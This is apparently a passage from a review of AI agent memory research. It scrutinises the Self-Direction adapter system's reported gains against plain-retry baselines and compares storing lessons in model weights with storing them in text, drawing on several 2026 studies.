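Training on explanations changes all of the model's weights. Self-Direction, the system in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026), instead keeps each lesson separate by storing it as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a program can add to a model and remove.

When the agent fails a task, the same model reads the record of the attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of the procedure it should have followed, under instructions not to include the answer. The program trains an adapter on these examples, which takes a total of about eight minutes on one data-centre chip, and saves it with a description of the task. Each adapter is about 85 megabytes, and the original weights stay frozen. After a later failure, the program can load the adapter whose description is most similar to the current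 task and have the agent try again. If that fails too, the program removes the adapter and the agent retries once more without it.

In the main result, success on GAIA's 165 questions rose from 36.4% with one attempt to 52.7% with a library of three adapters and up to three attempts. An answer key was used to decide when to stop retrying. In another run, three attempts without any adapter gained 10.9 points over one attempt. Retries alone could therefore account for about two thirds of the 16.3-point gain, in which case the adapters added about nine correct answers.

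Kansal and colleagues ran this test with three settings for how similar a task had to be. They retried 282 later failures with adapters from earlier tasks, and 41 of the retries (14.5%) succeeded. In a separate result, two plain retries solved 22 of 101 failed questions, so a single plain retry should solve at least 11% on average. The adapters' success rate was almost the same whether or not the old and new questions had the same difficulty level. The researchers conclude that lessons transfer easily between difficulty levels, but the rates would also match if the adapters had little effect.

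Their examples have the same problem. After an adapter was trained on counting a researcher's publications, the model correctly counted the edits to a Wikipedia page. The procedure could plausibly have transferred, since both tasks require going through every page of a long list. But the same adapter had failed to fix the task it came from, even though it was in use for 14 later successes under the loosest setting. Its lesson may have been general, or some of those retries may have succeeded without it.

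A cleaner test used adapters from 28 failures on GAIA's easiest level. The agent attempted 86 questions from the next level and failed 51. With the adapters, it solved nine of those 51, while one plain retry solved two. Kansal and colleagues also moved three adapters from Claw-Eval's operations tasks, such as managing scheduled jobs, to its workflow tasks, such as tracking weekly meetings. With them, the agent solved three of the six tasks it had failed. Two plain retries recover about a quarter of failures across Claw-Eval, so one or two of the six might have succeeded without the adapters. Both tests kept the same tools, so they show transfer to new cases and neighbouring task families, but not to a new domain.

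The evidence for same-case gains is stronger. Kansal and colleagues retested the agent three times on 185 tasks it had failed across three benchmarks, allowing up to two attempts per task each time. The agent solved 18.9% of the tasks all three times with its adapters, compared with 9.7% with plain retries.

Adapters, like written lessons, can be too specific or too broad. On GAIA, Self-Direction recovered 27.7% of failures when it trained an adapter for each one. A single adapter trained on all the failures recovered at most 16.7%. When Self-Direction chose the least similar adapter, it recovered 9.6%, less than a plain retry.

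Self-Direction also uses its lessons only after the first attempt has failed. This protects performance on tasks the model can already do, but the library can't help when only one attempt is possible. The model trained by Light and colleagues can make its first attempt using what it has learned.

### Lessons in text and lessons in weights

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that rules that hold in every context belong in the weights, while records of single episodes belong in an external store. Storing lessons in the weights also saves space in the prompt. In one run by Kansal and colleagues, the 101 GAIA failures produced about 362,000 tokens of examples, more than their model could read at once. A system that kept these examples as text could load only some of them, but it would have to find the right ones.

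On GAIA, the success rate was 10.3 points higher with adapters than with the same reflections in the prompt. However, the adapter system recovered seven of its 28 questions on its last plain retry, after the program had removed the adapter. Without those seven, the lead would be about six points.

Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, found the reverse with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a cube. Training a model on moves and lessons from an agent with a memory raised its success rate by only one point over training on the moves alone. Putting the stored lessons and their images into a trained model's prompt raised it by 34 points. When given the lessons, the original model did about as well as the trained ones.

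Tu's explanation is that training taught the model an average correction to its aim, but not how to vary that correction with the situation. Similarly, a model that keeps rewriting its notes loses the conditions under which they apply. However, the study covers only one training method, and on a harder task the prompt's advantage was only six points and not statistically significant. Tu also cites a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, in which lessons worked better in the weights, while procedures and facts about the current state worked better in the prompt. The best place for a lesson probably depends on how much its advice changes with the circumstances.

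People can also see what is wrong with a written lesson, as with the over-broad desk-lamp rule, and correct it. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that storing experience inside a model limits direct control over it. With Self-Direction, a person can at least read the examples used to train an adapter and delete the adapter if it does harm. But the examples only suggest what the adapter will do, and it works only with the model it was trained for, whereas other models can read a written lesson. Training on explanations leaves no separate lesson to remove.

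Some systems therefore keep text as a check on the weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) found that a model with memories in its weights forgot facts as they aged and could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. Its system has the model answer from its weights, then compares the answer with a text store. *ENGRAM* (2026) eventually deletes written records, but only after comparing the updated model without them to the original model with them. That test can show that the new weights work on the cases tried, but if they later fail on a different kind of case, the record that might have explained the mistake will be gone.
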